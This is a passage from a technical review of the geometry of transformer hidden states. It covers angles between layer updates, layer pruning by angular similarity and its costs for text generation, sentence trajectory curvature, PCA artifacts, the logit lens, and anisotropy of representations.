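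Liu and colleagues estimated the exponent for language models from 203 data points in DeepMind's Chinchilla study, which trained models of many sizes. They fitted the loss as a constant plus three terms, one each for width, depth and the number of training tokens. Each term falls as a power of its quantity, so the term for depth $\ell$ is proportional to $1/\ell^{\alpha}$. The exponent $\alpha$ was 1.2 ± 0.3, or 1.1 ± 0.2 when they did not count the first and last layers. When they resampled the data, it was 1.01 with a spread of 0.02. The two uncertainty estimates differ widely, but both exclude an exponent of 3.

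This still doesn't rule out a smooth path, because students of smooth teachers also had an exponent near 1 before they finished training. This phase lasted especially long when the teacher's probabilities were sharply peaked. These students' successive updates were more closely aligned than the averaging students', but still far from parallel, so large angles between updates are weak evidence against a smooth path. Liu and colleagues reject procedural assembly because it predicts an exponent of 3 once training has converged, but they don't show that the Chinchilla models had converged in this sense.

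Ensemble averaging also requires the updates to share a component. Perpendicular updates with lengths proportional to $1/\ell$ would move the state by only about $1/\sqrt{\ell}$ in total, so a very deep model would hardly change its input. A small shared component is enough to prevent this. One hundred perpendicular updates of length 1 add up to a vector of length 10. If every pair instead has a cosine of 0.1 (an angle of 84 degrees), the sum has length 33. Two neighboring updates can therefore be nearly perpendicular even though the layers together push the state in a common direction.

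Layers may also compose in a weaker sense, by forming groups with different functions and averaging within each group. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with Pythia-12B and the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown". They added noise to the embeddings of the landmark's name, which stopped the model from predicting "Seattle", and then restored one hidden state at a time. Restoring a state at the name recovered the prediction in an earlier group of layers, while restoring the state at "downtown" recovered it in a later group. The evidence comes from a single prompt, and the five smaller Pythia models they tried gave "Seattle" almost no probability even without the noise.

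Ensemble averaging is the best supported of the three hypotheses for the middle layers, but the angles themselves are mainly evidence against a strict form of composition. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that other mechanisms could produce the same angles and loss.

### Removing the layers that turn the state least

If many layers make similar small changes, a model may be able to do without some of them. Removing layers is called *pruning*, and several methods use the angles between hidden states to choose which layers to remove. Gromov and colleagues first choose a number $n$ of layers to remove. They measure the angular distance between the hidden state that enters layer $\ell$ and the one that enters layer $\ell+n$, at the last token of each text, and average it over many texts. They then remove the block of $n$ consecutive layers with the smallest distance. They can repair the damage,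 or "heal" the model, by training it briefly on ordinary web text.

They tested seven models with 2.7 to 70 billion parameters. The smallest distances were usually between deep layers, except in blocks that included the last layer, which turned the state a great deal. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, accuracy stayed nearly flat as they removed more layers and then dropped sharply to chance level. After healing, the drop came when they had removed 45 to 55 percent of layers from Llama-2 models, 35 percent from Mistral 7B, 25 percent from Phi-2 and 20 percent from Qwen models.

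Other measures showed damage much earlier. The error in predicting web text rose steadily with the number of layers removed, even after healing. Llama-2-70B's accuracy fell as soon as any layers were removed on both GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and HellaSwag, where the model chooses the most plausible continuation of a text. When the same model wrote out its reasoning before answering MMLU questions, its accuracy again stayed flat at first. Gromov and colleagues concluded that the deeper layers matter less for stored knowledge than for reasoning.

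A simpler rule ignores angles and removes the deepest layers except the last. Without healing (a little training after the layers are removed), it did much worse than selection by angle, but after healing the two were nearly equal.

*ShortGPT* (2024) scores each layer separately. Its *Block Influence* is one minus the cosine similarity between a layer's input and output, averaged over tokens:

$$\text{BI}_\ell = 1 - \text{average of } \cos(h_{\ell-1}, h_\ell).$$

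A turn of 26 degrees gives a score of 0.10, and a turn of 6 degrees gives 0.005. *ShortGPT* removes the layers with the lowest scores and reports that removing a low-scoring layer tends to do less damage. *Streamlining Redundant Layers to Compress Large Language Models* (2024) also uses cosine similarity, because depth biases the alternatives. Dot products tend to be larger between deep layers, and Euclidean distances tend to be smaller between early layers, as expected if the norm grows.

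These scores measure what a layer does to its own input. *FinerCut* instead removes one sublayer at a time and measures how much the model's final output changes. With a quarter of the layers removed and no healing, the methods compare as follows on eight multiple-choice tests:

| Selection method | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 68.0% | 75.5% |
| Block Influence | 40.6% | 71.0% |
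| Gromov and colleagues' angular distance | 40.6% | 70.7% |
| Angle between final outputs | 56.3% | 73.3% |
| Difference between output probabilities | 60.1% | 74.1% |

In the smaller model, pruning based on the angle measured at the output worked much better than pruning based on the angle measured at the layer. Part of the advantage may come from the fact that *FinerCut* can remove attention and MLP sublayers separately. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the choice of angle made little difference.

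A poor choice of layers can also lead to wrong conclusions about what layers do. *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues, 2026) repeated the HellaSwag experiment with Llama-3-8B, but removed the layers whose loss reduced accuracy least on the task's training questions. The model stayed above 75 percent accuracy after losing 22 percent of its layers. The immediate decline on HellaSwag therefore depended partly on how the layers were selected, and isn't good evidence that reasoning requires every deep layer.

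### Pruned models fail when they have to write

Multiple-choice tests make pruning look safer than it is. He et al. removed either eight attention sublayers or eight MLP sublayers from Mistral-7B-Instruct, without further training.

| Version | Average of five multiple-choice tests | GSM8K | Average of five generation tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 69.3% | 48.4% | 22.3% |
| Without eight attention sublayers | 69.8% | 36.2% | 13.2% |
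| Without eight MLP sublayers | 64.3% | 0.0% | 0.8% |

In Qwen2.5-7B, He and colleagues found that removing a single sublayer usually barely changed the direction of the hidden states and logits but changed the probabilities far more. For example, if the removal swaps two logits of 10 and 9, the vectors (10, 9) and (9, 10) still have a cosine similarity of 0.994, but the probabilities change from 73 and 27 percent to 27 and 73. In a multiple-choice test, only the logits of a few answer options matter, and their order often stays the same. During generation, a changed probability can lead to a different token, which then becomes part of the input for every later token.

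The damage is greatest when the model has to write a long answer. *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains* (2025) used *ShortGPT* to prune Qwen3-8B. MMLU accuracy declined gradually, but the score on AIME24, a set of competition math problems that require thousands of tokens of reasoning, collapsed after one layer was removed and was close to zero with 10 percent of layers gone. *From LLMs to LRMs* (2026) describes the same problem with two other pruning methods, which skip layers dynamically. Their models produced repetitive, incoherent text at a pruning ratio of 20 percent.

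Further training restores only part of the performance lost to pruning. Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, removed a quarter of the layers from several models, using Block Influence as one of two selection methods, and trained the pruned models on answers written by the originals. Llama-3.1-8B recovered about 90 percent of its original performance on multiple-choice tests but only 63.4 percent on generation. Training all its parameters on GSM8K problems then raised its GSM8K score from 0.9 to 51.5 percent, still far below the original 79.3. Qwen2.5-7B's score rose from 2.1 to 65.2 percent, compared with 89.4 before pruning.

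Errors that build up over a long answer cannot fully explain why removing a layer hurts accuracy. Shrestha and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B 200 short problems such as (7 + 5) − 6 and checked only the first token of the answer. Removing a single layer near the middle still greatly reduced accuracy. In Qwen2.5-7B, removing layer 23 produced many more unbalanced parentheses in code. Some layers therefore perform specific computations that a test of general knowledge may never require.

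### Does a small angle mean an unimportant layer?

*Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* (2026) classifies layers as "idle" if their cosine similarity with the adjacent layer exceeds 0.95. However, a cosine similarity of 0.95 corresponds to a turn of about 18 degrees, which requires a perpendicular update about a third as long as the hidden state.

We should also expect high similarity in any deep residual network. If a model's updates all have length 1 and independent random directions, the hidden state has a norm of about 5 after 25 updates. The next update then turns it by only about 11 degrees, leaving a cosine of 0.98. By this measure the layer would count as idle, although its update is as long as the others and its direction is just as independent.

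Small turns can add up, too. If each turn goes in a new direction, perpendicular to the starting state and to all earlier turns, the cosines multiply. Ten turns of 0.45 radians then give

$$\cos\theta_{\text{total}} = (\cos 0.45)^{10} = 0.35,$$

or about 70 degrees, and 22 of them give 84 degrees. Even six "idle" layers with cosines of 0.95 could together turn the state by 43 degrees. Measuring the distance across a whole block, as Gromov and colleagues do, avoids this particular problem.

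The direction of a turn can matter far more than its size. In the largest Llama-2 model, the normalized final state has length 90.5 if we ignore the learned gain, and the average token row in the unembedding has length 1.52. Suppose two rows of that average length are perpendicular and their tokens have equal logits. Turning the final state one degree directly toward the first token and away from the second changes the difference between their logits by 3.4, which makes the first token 30 times as likely as the second. A one-degree turn in a random direction would typically change the difference by about 0.04.

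Later layers can also amplify a small change. Suppose a layer adds a perpendicular component of length 1 to a state of norm 100, which turns the state by about 0.6 degrees. If a later layer multiplies this component by 100 and adds the result to the state, the total turn grows to about 45 degrees.

Hinostroza and colleagues turn this "snowball effect" into a theorem. For any dataset of distinct inputs and any small positive number $\epsilon$, they construct a transformer that answers every question correctly and in which one layer has a Block Influence of $\epsilon$, the lowest of any layer. Removing that layer makes every answer wrong. The other layers get higher scores because they make large changes in dimensions that do not affect the answer.

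The theorem only shows that such a model can exist, but something similar happens in OLMo, an openly released language model. Its layer 16 has a very low cosine-based score, yet removing it reduces accuracy by 66 percent on average over ten datasets. Hinostroza and colleagues compared angles with the accuracy lost by removing each of the 28 middle layers of three models. The strength of the correlation was 0.46 in Pythia, 0.23 in Mistral and 0.15 in OLMo, so the angle accounted for between 2 and 21 percent of the variation in accuracy loss.

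They also report that cosine similarity gave a layer the wrong rank in 93.8 percent of cases. This number is less striking than it looks, since a random ranking of 28 layers would be wrong in 96.4 percent, and ranking a layer fifth instead of fourth counts as an error. By their criterion, 53.6 percent of cases were substantial errors. They left out the first and last two layers, whose importance is obvious, and including them would probably have raised the correlations.

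A layer's importance also depends on the task. Removing layer 14 from OLMo reduced its accuracy by about 41 percent on a set of math problems but by only 1 percent on a set of programming tasks. Cosine-based scores were nearly the same for all ten datasets, so they could not show this difference.

Some evidence supports angles. *Where to Adapt Matters* (2026) finds that in three Llama models and Mistral-7B, layers that turn the state more tend to have higher Fisher scores, which measure how strongly the model's predictions respond to small changes in a layer's weights. The correlations are strong for both mathematics and programming. But Fisher scores measure where fine-tuning has the most effect, and a layer can be essential even if small changes to its weights barely affect the predictions.

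*ReplaceMe* (Shopkhoev, Ali and colleagues, 2025) compared selection by cosine similarity with an exhaustive search. Selection by cosine similarity consistently found the best or nearly the best block of consecutive layers to remove. The method then replaces the block with a matrix, fitted on a small set of texts to approximate what the block did, and merges this matrix into the preceding MLP. With a quarter of its layers removed, Llama-2-7B kept 92.5 percent of its average score on ten benchmarks without retraining, compared with 90.3 percent for Gromov and colleagues' method with retraining. A small angle may thus identify blocks that are easy to approximate, at least for tests like these, even when their contribution is worth keeping.

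Angles are a safer guide when the purpose only requires hidden states to point in similar directions. *Group-SAE* trains one sparse autoencoder per group of neighboring layers instead of one per layer. It groups layers by angular distance and adds groups until the average of each group's largest internal distance falls below 0.2, or 36 degrees. This cut training compute by up to half in three Pythia models, with only a slight loss in reconstruction quality. The last layer still needed its own autoencoder.

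## The shape of the whole path through the layers

The hidden states of one token, taken in order from the first layer to the last, form a path, or *trajectory*. The *path length* $P$ is the sum of the lengths of all updates, and the *end-to-end distance* $C$ is the length of the straight line from the first state to the last:

$$P = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\|\Delta_\ell\|, \qquad C = \|h_L - h_0\| .$$

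The ratio $P/C$ is 1 for a straight path and larger for any other. The *curvature* at a layer is the angle between two successive updates:

$$\kappa_\ell = \arccos\frac{\Delta_\ell\cdot\Delta_{\ell+1}}{\|\Delta_\ell\|\,\|\Delta_{\ell+1}\|} .$$

The angle between successive updates differs from the angle through which the hidden state itself turns. If a state moves from (100, 0) to (101, 0) and then to (101, 1), it turns by only 0.6 degrees, but its two updates are perpendicular.

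The same formulas work for the hidden states of successive tokens at one layer. Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, call the path across layers *vertical* and the path across tokens *horizontal*. The two need different baselines, because each vertical step is an update that a layer adds to the state, while a horizontal step is only the difference between the states of two tokens.

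### What random paths look like

The natural comparison for a path across layers is a sum of independent random steps. In thousands of dimensions, such steps are nearly perpendicular to each other. After $n$ steps of length 1, the path length is $n$ and the end-to-end distance is about $\sqrt{n}$.

For a path across tokens, a better comparison is a series of independently drawn points. Let $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ be three such points with mean zero and typical length $s$. The steps $x_2 - x_1$ and $x_3 - x_2$ both contain $x_2$, but with opposite signs. Their dot product is therefore about $-s^2$, while each has a squared length of about $2s^2$. This gives a cosine of about −1/2 and an angle of about 120 degrees. The three points form a nearly equilateral triangle, and a path around an equilateral triangle turns by 120 degrees at each corner. Adding the same vector to all three points does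 not change this angle, because the vector cancels in the differences.

| Path with 24 equal steps | Curvature | $P/C$ |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0° | 1 |
| Half circle | 7.5° | 1.6 |
| Independent random steps | about 90° | about 4.9 |
| Steps between independent points | about 120° | about 24 |

A large angle alone is therefore not a sign of structure. Unrelated points would produce a curvature of more than 110 degrees, even though 110 degrees looks like a sharp reversal.

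The ratio $P/C$ depends heavily on the longest steps. Suppose 24 updates are mutually perpendicular, the first 23 with length 1 and the last with length 50. The path length is 73 and the end-to-end distance is about 50.2, so the ratio is only about 1.5, even though the path turns 90 degrees at every layer. Updates often get longer with depth, so a low ratio need not mean that they point in a common direction.

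### PCA can draw smooth curves from random walks

Researchers often plot paths with principal component analysis (PCA), which projects points onto the directions in which they vary most. The projection can turn a random path into a smooth curve.

In a high-dimensional random walk, the squared distance between two points is nearly proportional to the number of steps between them. The direction of greatest variation therefore separates early points from late ones, and the next direction separates the middle of the path from both ends. For a long walk, the coordinate along the $k$-th principal component at a fraction $t$ of the way is proportional to $\cos(k\pi t)$, and that component accounts for $6/(\pi^2k^2)$ of the variance. This is 61 percent for the first component and 15 percent for the second. The path's coordinates along these two components trace a parabola, because $\cos 2\pi t =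 2\cos^2\pi t - 1$. Plots that use later components show waves and loops.

A random walk with only about 25 points would also produce a smooth arc that captures three quarters of the variance. Angles and distances in the full space, and effects on the model's output, are better evidence than the plot.

### Do sentences follow straighter paths in the middle layers?

The best-known result on curvature concerns the path across tokens. Research on vision had suggested that the brain represents a video as a straighter path than the raw images do, which would make the next moment easier to extrapolate. In *Large language models implicitly learn to straighten neural sentence trajectories*, Hosseini and Fedorenko (2023) tested whether language models do something similar. They ran 8,408 sentences of 6 to 19 words through GPT-2 XL and calculated the average curvature of each sentence's path at every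 layer.

The curvature fell by roughly ten degrees from the first layer to the middle ones, then rose again in the late layers for some sentences. An untrained GPT-2 XL showed no systematic change. Among five GPT-2 models with 82 million to 1.6 billion parameters, larger ones straightened the path more. The drop also grew with more training text, up to about 100 million tokens.

Later work supports the basic finding. *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (2026) measured straightening on 600 text passages in Gemma-2-27B, a much larger and newer model. It peaked in layers 15 to 25 and was weaker when the text was random. Together with the untrained control, this is good evidence that the effect comes from training and depends on meaningful text.

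Even in the middle layers, where the path is straighter, it bends more sharply than a random walk would. In Hosseini and Fedorenko's plots for layers 1 and 20, the curvature of sentences lies between about 100 and 130 degrees.

This is a problem for the proposed explanation that a straight path lets the model predict the next state by linear extrapolation. Suppose all steps have length $s$ and consecutive steps meet at an angle $\theta$. Repeating the last step then gives a squared error of $2s^2(1-\cos\theta)$, while predicting no movement gives $s^2$. Extrapolation is better only if $\theta$ is below 60 degrees. At 110 degrees, its squared error is 2.7 times that of predicting no movement. A model could still extrapolate within a few dimensions in which the path is much straighter, but we can't tell that from the average curvature over all dimensions.

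Hosseini and Fedorenko mention another possibility, that the hidden states contain slowly changing information about the context. If neighboring states have a correlation of $\rho$ after we subtract their mean, and states two tokens apart have a correlation of $\rho^2$, the cosine between successive steps is $-(1-\rho)/2$. The curvature is then 120 degrees when $\rho = 0$ and 110 degrees when $\rho = 0.3$. A moderate similarity between neighboring states could therefore account for a drop of ten degrees without any extrapolation.

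*Trajectory Dynamics in Language Model Hidden States Predict Human Processing Costs* (2026) also casts doubt on extrapolation. At the layer most relevant for prediction, it finds almost no persistence of direction from one word to the next, and it concludes that the model does not use the trajectory for its own processing. Even so, words that make the representation deviate from its recent trajectory are harder for people to process.

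Two further experiments link curvature to predictability. Hosseini and Fedorenko gave GPT-2 XL the first three tokens of 5,815 sentences and had it generate the next seven, always choosing the most likely token. From about layer 7 onward, these continuations followed straighter paths than the human-written ones. But this method favors common words and repeated phrases, so the two sets also differ in vocabulary. In the other experiment, sentences with less predictable words had more curved paths in the middle layers, but the correlation was weak.

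### Does curvature affect the prediction?

*Representational Curvature Modulates Behavioral Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (King, Fedorenko and Hosseini, 2026) looks at single tokens instead of whole sentences. It compares the curvature over the last few tokens with the *entropy* of the model's prediction, which is high when many next tokens are about equally likely. In GPT-2 XL and Pythia-2.8B, entropy tended to be lower when the path was straighter, especially near the layers with the least curvature. The correlation peaked at about 0.15, so curvature accounted for at most about 2 percent of the variation in entropy.

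To test whether curvature affects entropy or only correlates with it, King and colleagues changed hidden states directly. At a middle layer, they moved one token's state by a fifth of its distance to the next token's state, in 300 different ways per token, and measured the change in entropy. Moves in random directions showed no reliable relation between curvature and entropy, nor did moves along the directions in which hidden states vary most. Moves in the plane of the two most recent steps did show a reliable relation, even after the researchers matched the sizes of the changes in curvature.

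This shows that not every change in curvature affects the prediction, but it is weaker evidence that curvature itself causes the prediction to change. Moving the state within that plane also changes its distance from the preceding tokens' states, which could affect the prediction regardless of what happens to the angle.

In a third experiment, King and colleagues trained 12-layer models with a penalty on curvature in two middle layers. Entropy fell slightly on all three test datasets, and it rose on two of them when the penalty was reversed. Both results include only sentences whose curvature had changed in the intended direction. The models' prediction error stayed about the same, so straighter paths made the models a little more confident but no better at prediction. If models predicted text mainly by straightening these paths, we would expect the penalty to help more.

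### An apparent zigzag

The 120-degree baseline matters even more for *The Geometry of Thought* (Anderson, 2026). Anderson recorded more than 25,000 paths across tokens while two Llama 3 models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, reasoned about law, science, programming and mathematics. The average cosine between successive steps was about −0.4 in every field and at both sizes. Anderson calls this a "universal oscillatory signature" and suggests that attention and MLP layers push in opposite directions.

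A cosine of −0.4 corresponds to 114 degrees. Independent points would give −0.5, so these paths reverse less than paths through unrelated hidden states would. By the formula above, a correlation of 0.2 between neighboring tokens is enough to produce the reported value. The baseline does not depend on the text's subject, so it is unsurprising that the value hardly varies between fields. A contest between attention and MLP sublayers would take place within the path across layers, which this cosine does not measure.

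Jaca and colleagues apply chaos theory to paths across tokens. They change the embedding of a prompt slightly and report that the paths separate in sudden jumps. We would expect such jumps in text generation, because a small change has little effect until it leads the model to choose a different token. An analysis of the sublayers' derivatives gives the more specific result that attention and MLP sublayers amplify small disturbances, while normalization and residual connections counteract this.

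### Paths of unrelated texts form a bundle

Paths through the layers have a similar shape even when the texts have little in common. In *Lines of Thought in Large Language Models*, Sarfati, Liu and colleagues (2024) cut a long text, mainly Thoreau's *Walden*, into several thousand pieces of 50 tokens each. They ran the pieces through GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers and $d$ = 1,024, and tracked the hidden state of each piece's last token. The paths formed a bundle around their average.

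Independent random walks would spread out in all directions, so the paths in the bundle clearly stay closer together than that baseline predicts. But paths would also stay together if each layer added the same vector to every hidden state, plus a smaller part that depended on the text. A bundle therefore shows that the updates for different texts have a large shared part, but it doesn't show that this part does anything useful.

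Sarfati and colleagues also tested how many dimensions the model needs. After each layer, they found the principal directions of the whole collection of states and kept only each state's components along the first 256. This preserved most of the model's final token probabilities. The principal directions rotate from layer to layer, so the model uses more than 256 dimensions across all its layers. This test is stronger evidence than the plots because it measures the effect on the output.

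They then approximated the movement of the whole bundle by an equation. With $x(t)$ for the state after layer $t$,

$$x(t+\tau) = R(t+\tau)\,\Lambda(t,\tau)\,R(t)^{\top}x(t) + w(t,\tau).$$

The matrix $R(t)$ contains the principal directions after layer $t$. Read from right to left, the equation expresses the state in these directions, stretches each component as much as the whole bundle stretches in that direction between the two layers, and then turns the result into the principal directions of the later layer. For example, if a state has components 2 and 1, and the bundle grows by half in the first direction but not in the second, the new components are 3 and 1.

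The last term, $w$, is random. It stands for information from the rest of the prompt, which the equation leaves out because it follows a single token. The transformer's own calculation is not random. The equation therefore describes where a typical state goes, but it cannot explain why two prompts lead to different answers, because most of that difference is in $w$.

Sarfati and colleagues emphasize how few parameters the equation needs. The number is small compared with the model, where one layer of GPT-2 medium has about 12.6 million parameters, but a rotation in 1,024 dimensions still has about 524,000 free parameters.

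### The state turns toward the vocabulary late

The model predicts the next token from the hidden state at the end of the path. Wendler and colleagues studied when the hidden state starts to resemble a prediction, using prompts with an obvious next word, such as the Chinese translation of the French "fleur" (flower). They applied the unembedding to the hidden state after every layer. This technique, the *logit lens*, shows which token the model would predict if it stopped at that layer.

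They also measured angles. Their *token energy* compares the state's cosines with all token rows of the unembedding to the cosines of the token rows with each other:

$$E(h)^2 = \frac{\text{average of }\cos^2(h, w_t)\text{ over all tokens } t}{\text{average of }\cos^2(w_s, w_t)\text{ over all pairs } s, t} .$$

A typical token row has an energy of about 100 percent. In the largest Llama-2 model, translation into Chinese went through three phases:

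| Layers | Entropy of the prediction | Favored language | Token energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | about 14 of 15 bits | none | about 20% |
| 41–70 | 1 to 2 bits | English | about 20% |
| 71–80 | low | Chinese | rises to 30% |

In the second phase, the logit lens already gives the right word, but in English. The token energy is low, which means that most of the hidden state lies in directions with little effect on the logits. Wendler and colleagues therefore suggest that the middle layers represent concepts rather than translate into English first, and that these concepts lie closer to English words because English makes up about 90 percent of the training text.

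Norm growth cannot explain the rise in token energy, because cosines do not depend on the norm. The level of 20 percent is harder to interpret. If the token rows covered all directions evenly, every vector would have an energy of 100 percent, but the rows are unevenly spread, so a random direction would score lower. Wendler and colleagues compare the state with a typical token rather than a random direction. It is therefore unclear how unusual 20 percent is, and the change between layers is better evidence than the level.

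Their paper also has a figure showing the paths of translation prompts passing through a cluster of English words before they reach the Chinese ones. The distances in the figure come from logit lens probabilities, so it illustrates the sequence of predictions rather than mapping the hidden states themselves.

The last phase may also explain why the path across tokens becomes more curved again in the final layers. *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* suggests that these layers may have to undo the straighter arrangement to produce separate words.

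### Path shape as a sign of difficulty

Hard problems might send the hidden state along a more winding path if they require more processing. *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers* (Pandey, Singh and Mahdid, 2026) reports such a pattern in GPT-2 small, TinyLlama-1.1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B. The average curvature across layers was 41 to 48 degrees for 30 short multi-step reasoning prompts and 15 to 18 degrees for 30 short prompts with simple variations in wording, such as "cat" and "a cat".

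All these values are far below the 90 degrees expected between random steps. They are also surprisingly low given that Liu and colleagues found large angles between successive updates in the Pythia models. The difference may come from the method, because Pandey and colleagues usually averaged the hidden states of all tokens in a prompt before measuring the path. Averaging keeps what the tokens share and cancels much of what distinguishes them, and a first token with an enormous norm can dominate the result. For some single-word targets they used one token instead of the average, which could explain part of the difference between kinds of prompts.

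In one control, using models with random weights, the kinds of prompts differed by less than 3 degrees, so the difference seen in trained models does depend on training. Another control, shuffling the order of the layers, is a less demanding test because neighboring states in a residual stream are similar even when all updates are random, and shuffling destroys that similarity in any model. Neither control rules out an effect of prompt length or of the averaging.

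Pandey and colleagues also claim that the two meanings of an ambiguous word like "bank" separate gradually with depth. They report a 5.6-fold increase in distance for GPT-2 in the text, but the figure's caption gives 6.5 and attributes it to "mock data". This claim should not count as evidence until someone repeats the measurement.

*Linguistic boundaries emerge from pressure-constrained processing dynamics* (He, Homan and Hinzen, 2026) uses path shape to study sentence endings in English stories. In Qwen3-4B, the average curvature across layers and the ratio $P/C$ dropped at the last word of a sentence and recovered afterward. The path across tokens also straightened at that word. Measures of grammatical and semantic difficulty did not fully account for these changes. The paper suggests that a word's meaning settles more directly once the sentence is complete.

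Punctuation could explain at least part of this more simply. The study averages the hidden states of all tokens that belong to a word, including a period attached to it. If the states of the word and the period are independent, their average has half the usual variance, and the cosine between the steps into and out of it rises from −1/2 to −1/3. This alone would reduce the curvature across tokens from 120 to 109 degrees. Across layers, a period may take a different path from a word. In Llama-2-7B, for example, the first period can have massive activations. Measuring the words without their punctuation would show how much of the effect remains.

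Chain-of-Embedding, a method from 2024, combines the changes in norm and angle along the layer path into a score that estimates whether the model's answer is right. The relevant baseline for this score is the probability that the model assigns to its own answer, rather than random paths. The score should predict errors better than that probability does among questions of the same type and answers of similar length. Otherwise it may only distinguish easy tasks from hard ones.

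### Paths through repeated layers

In an ordinary transformer, each layer has its own weights, so successive updates come from different functions. A recurrent-depth model instead runs the same block of layers several times before it predicts a token. Over these loops, the hidden state can settle into a regular pattern in which its steps shrink, turn or trace an orbit.

A toy model shows how to tell these cases apart. Suppose the loop has a fixed point $h^*$, a state that the block leaves unchanged. Near $h^*$, suppose each pass multiplies the distance to $h^*$ by $\rho$ and rotates the state around $h^*$ by an angle $\theta$ in some plane. Each step is then $\rho$ times as long as the previous one and is turned by $\theta$ from it, so the curvature measures the rotation and the ratio of successive step lengths measures the shrinking.

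| Shrinking factor $\rho$ | Rotation $\theta$ | Path |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0° | straight toward the fixed point |
| 0.5 | 90° | spiral into the fixed point |
| 1 | 90° | orbit that closes after four steps |
| 0.5 | 180° | shrinking zigzag across the fixed point |

End-to-end distance can distinguish an orbit from a random walk, but curvature alone cannot, because random steps also meet at 90 degrees. After four steps of length 1, the orbit is back where it started, while the random walk is about 2 away. This comparison has to use the full space, because PCA projections of random walks can also form loops.

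## Angles between different tokens, and why they are small

In trained transformers, the hidden states of unrelated tokens often point in similar directions, whereas random directions in thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular. At the last layer of GPT-2, even two random words from different sentences have a cosine similarity close to 1. Hidden states like these are *anisotropic*, meaning they don't spread evenly over all directions, so any cosine similarity needs to be compared with a baseline from the same model.

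### Measuring anisotropy

The classic measurement comes from *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019), which defines a layer's anisotropy as the average cosine similarity between randomly chosen words from different contexts. The study compared GPT-2 and BERT with ELMo, an older recurrent model. In GPT-2, the average was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8, then rose to nearly 1 at layer 12. BERT and ELMo also tended to become more anisotropic with depth. Only ELMo's input layer, which ignores context, was close to isotropic.

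Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, repeated the measurement on Wikipedia articles with 500,000 random token pairs. They also included RoBERTa and XLNet, two other transformers with 12 layers and $d$ = 768. Their average cosines were:

| Layer | GPT-2 | BERT | RoBERTa | XLNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 0.55 | 0.28 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| 8 | 0.46 | 0.33 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
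| 11 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.70 | 0.98 |
| 12 | 0.89 | 0.37 | 0.75 | 0.88 |

GPT-2's values are somewhat lower here than in the earlier study, probably because the texts and samples differ. The increase with depth is not steady, and in both BERT and XLNet the last layer is less anisotropic than the one before it.

Ethayarajh used these averages as baselines for three measures of how much context affects a word's representation. *Self-similarity* is the average cosine between a word's vectors in different sentences. *Intra-sentence similarity* is the average cosine between each word vector in a sentence and the mean of that sentence's word vectors. *Maximum explainable variance* is the largest share of the variation among a word's vectors that lies along any single direction.

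If random words had an average cosine of 0, a self-similarity of 0.95 would suggest that context hardly matters. But if random words average 0.99, it means that occurrences of the same word are less alike than random words are. Ethayarajh therefore subtracted the average cosine of random words from both similarities and adjusted the explained variance correspondingly.

After adjustment, self-similarity fell with depth in all three models and was close to zero at GPT-2's last layer. Words such as "the" and "of" varied most, although they have few distinct meanings. On average, a single direction explained less than 5 percent of the variation in a word's representation, so one fixed vector per word would be a poor substitute for contextual representations. In BERT and ELMo, but not in GPT-2, words in the same sentence appeared more alike than random words.

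Subtracting a baseline of 0.99 leaves even identical vectors with an adjusted self-similarity of only 0.01, so the low value at GPT-2's last layer is partly a result of the subtraction. Dividing the difference by one minus the baseline would put all layers on the same scale.

The sentence measure has a different problem, because a sentence's mean includes the word being compared with it. Suppose a sentence has ten words of equal norm, and any two of them have a cosine of 0.3, the same as random words. Each word then has a cosine of $\sqrt{0.3 + 0.7/10} = 0.61$ with the mean, and subtracting the 0.3 for random words leaves 0.31. Ethayarajh reports adjusted values above 0.20 for all but one layer of BERT and ELMo, so these values aren't evidence that words in a sentence are more alike than random words. GPT-2's lower values may be due to the first token, whose large norm can dominate the sentence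 mean.

### A shared offset

The simplest cause of small angles is a vector that all hidden states have in common, as in the earlier example where it raised the cosine of unrelated tokens to 0.1. In general, if this shared offset has length $m$ and the states deviate from it by independent vectors of typical length $s$, then

$$\text{average cosine} \approx \frac{m^2}{m^2+s^2} = \frac{1}{1+(s/m)^2}.$$

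The states form a cloud whose center is at distance $m$ from the origin. The angles between states get smaller as $m$ grows relative to the size of the cloud.

Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, measured both lengths in GPT-2 and Gemma-2 2B. For each of the 1,000 most frequent vocabulary tokens, they averaged the hidden states over all the token's occurrences. They then calculated how far these averages lie from their common center. The last column below gives the formula's results for their measurements.

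| Model and layer | Offset $m$ | Mean distance $s$ | $s/m$ | Implied cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 0 | 2.4 | 2.7 | 1.12 | 0.44 |
| GPT-2, layer 6 | 54.1 | 44.1 | 0.81 | 0.60 |
| GPT-2, layer 11 | 166.3 | 78.6 | 0.47 | 0.82 |
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 379.1 | 114.8 | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| Gemma-2, layer 0 | 25.5 | 78.3 | 3.07 | 0.10 |
| Gemma-2, layer 6 | 50.2 | 54.8 | 1.09 | 0.46 |
| Gemma-2, layer 13 | 94.5 | 65.5 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
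| Gemma-2, layer 26 | 424.3 | 280.6 | 0.66 | 0.70 |

From layer 1 to layer 12 of GPT-2, the offset grows elevenfold, but the tokens' distance from it grows only about fourfold. The layers must therefore add a large shared component to all tokens. This fits the finding that the paths of unrelated texts form a bundle. In Gemma-2, the offset and the distance grow at similar rates in the later layers, so the implied cosine stays near 0.7.

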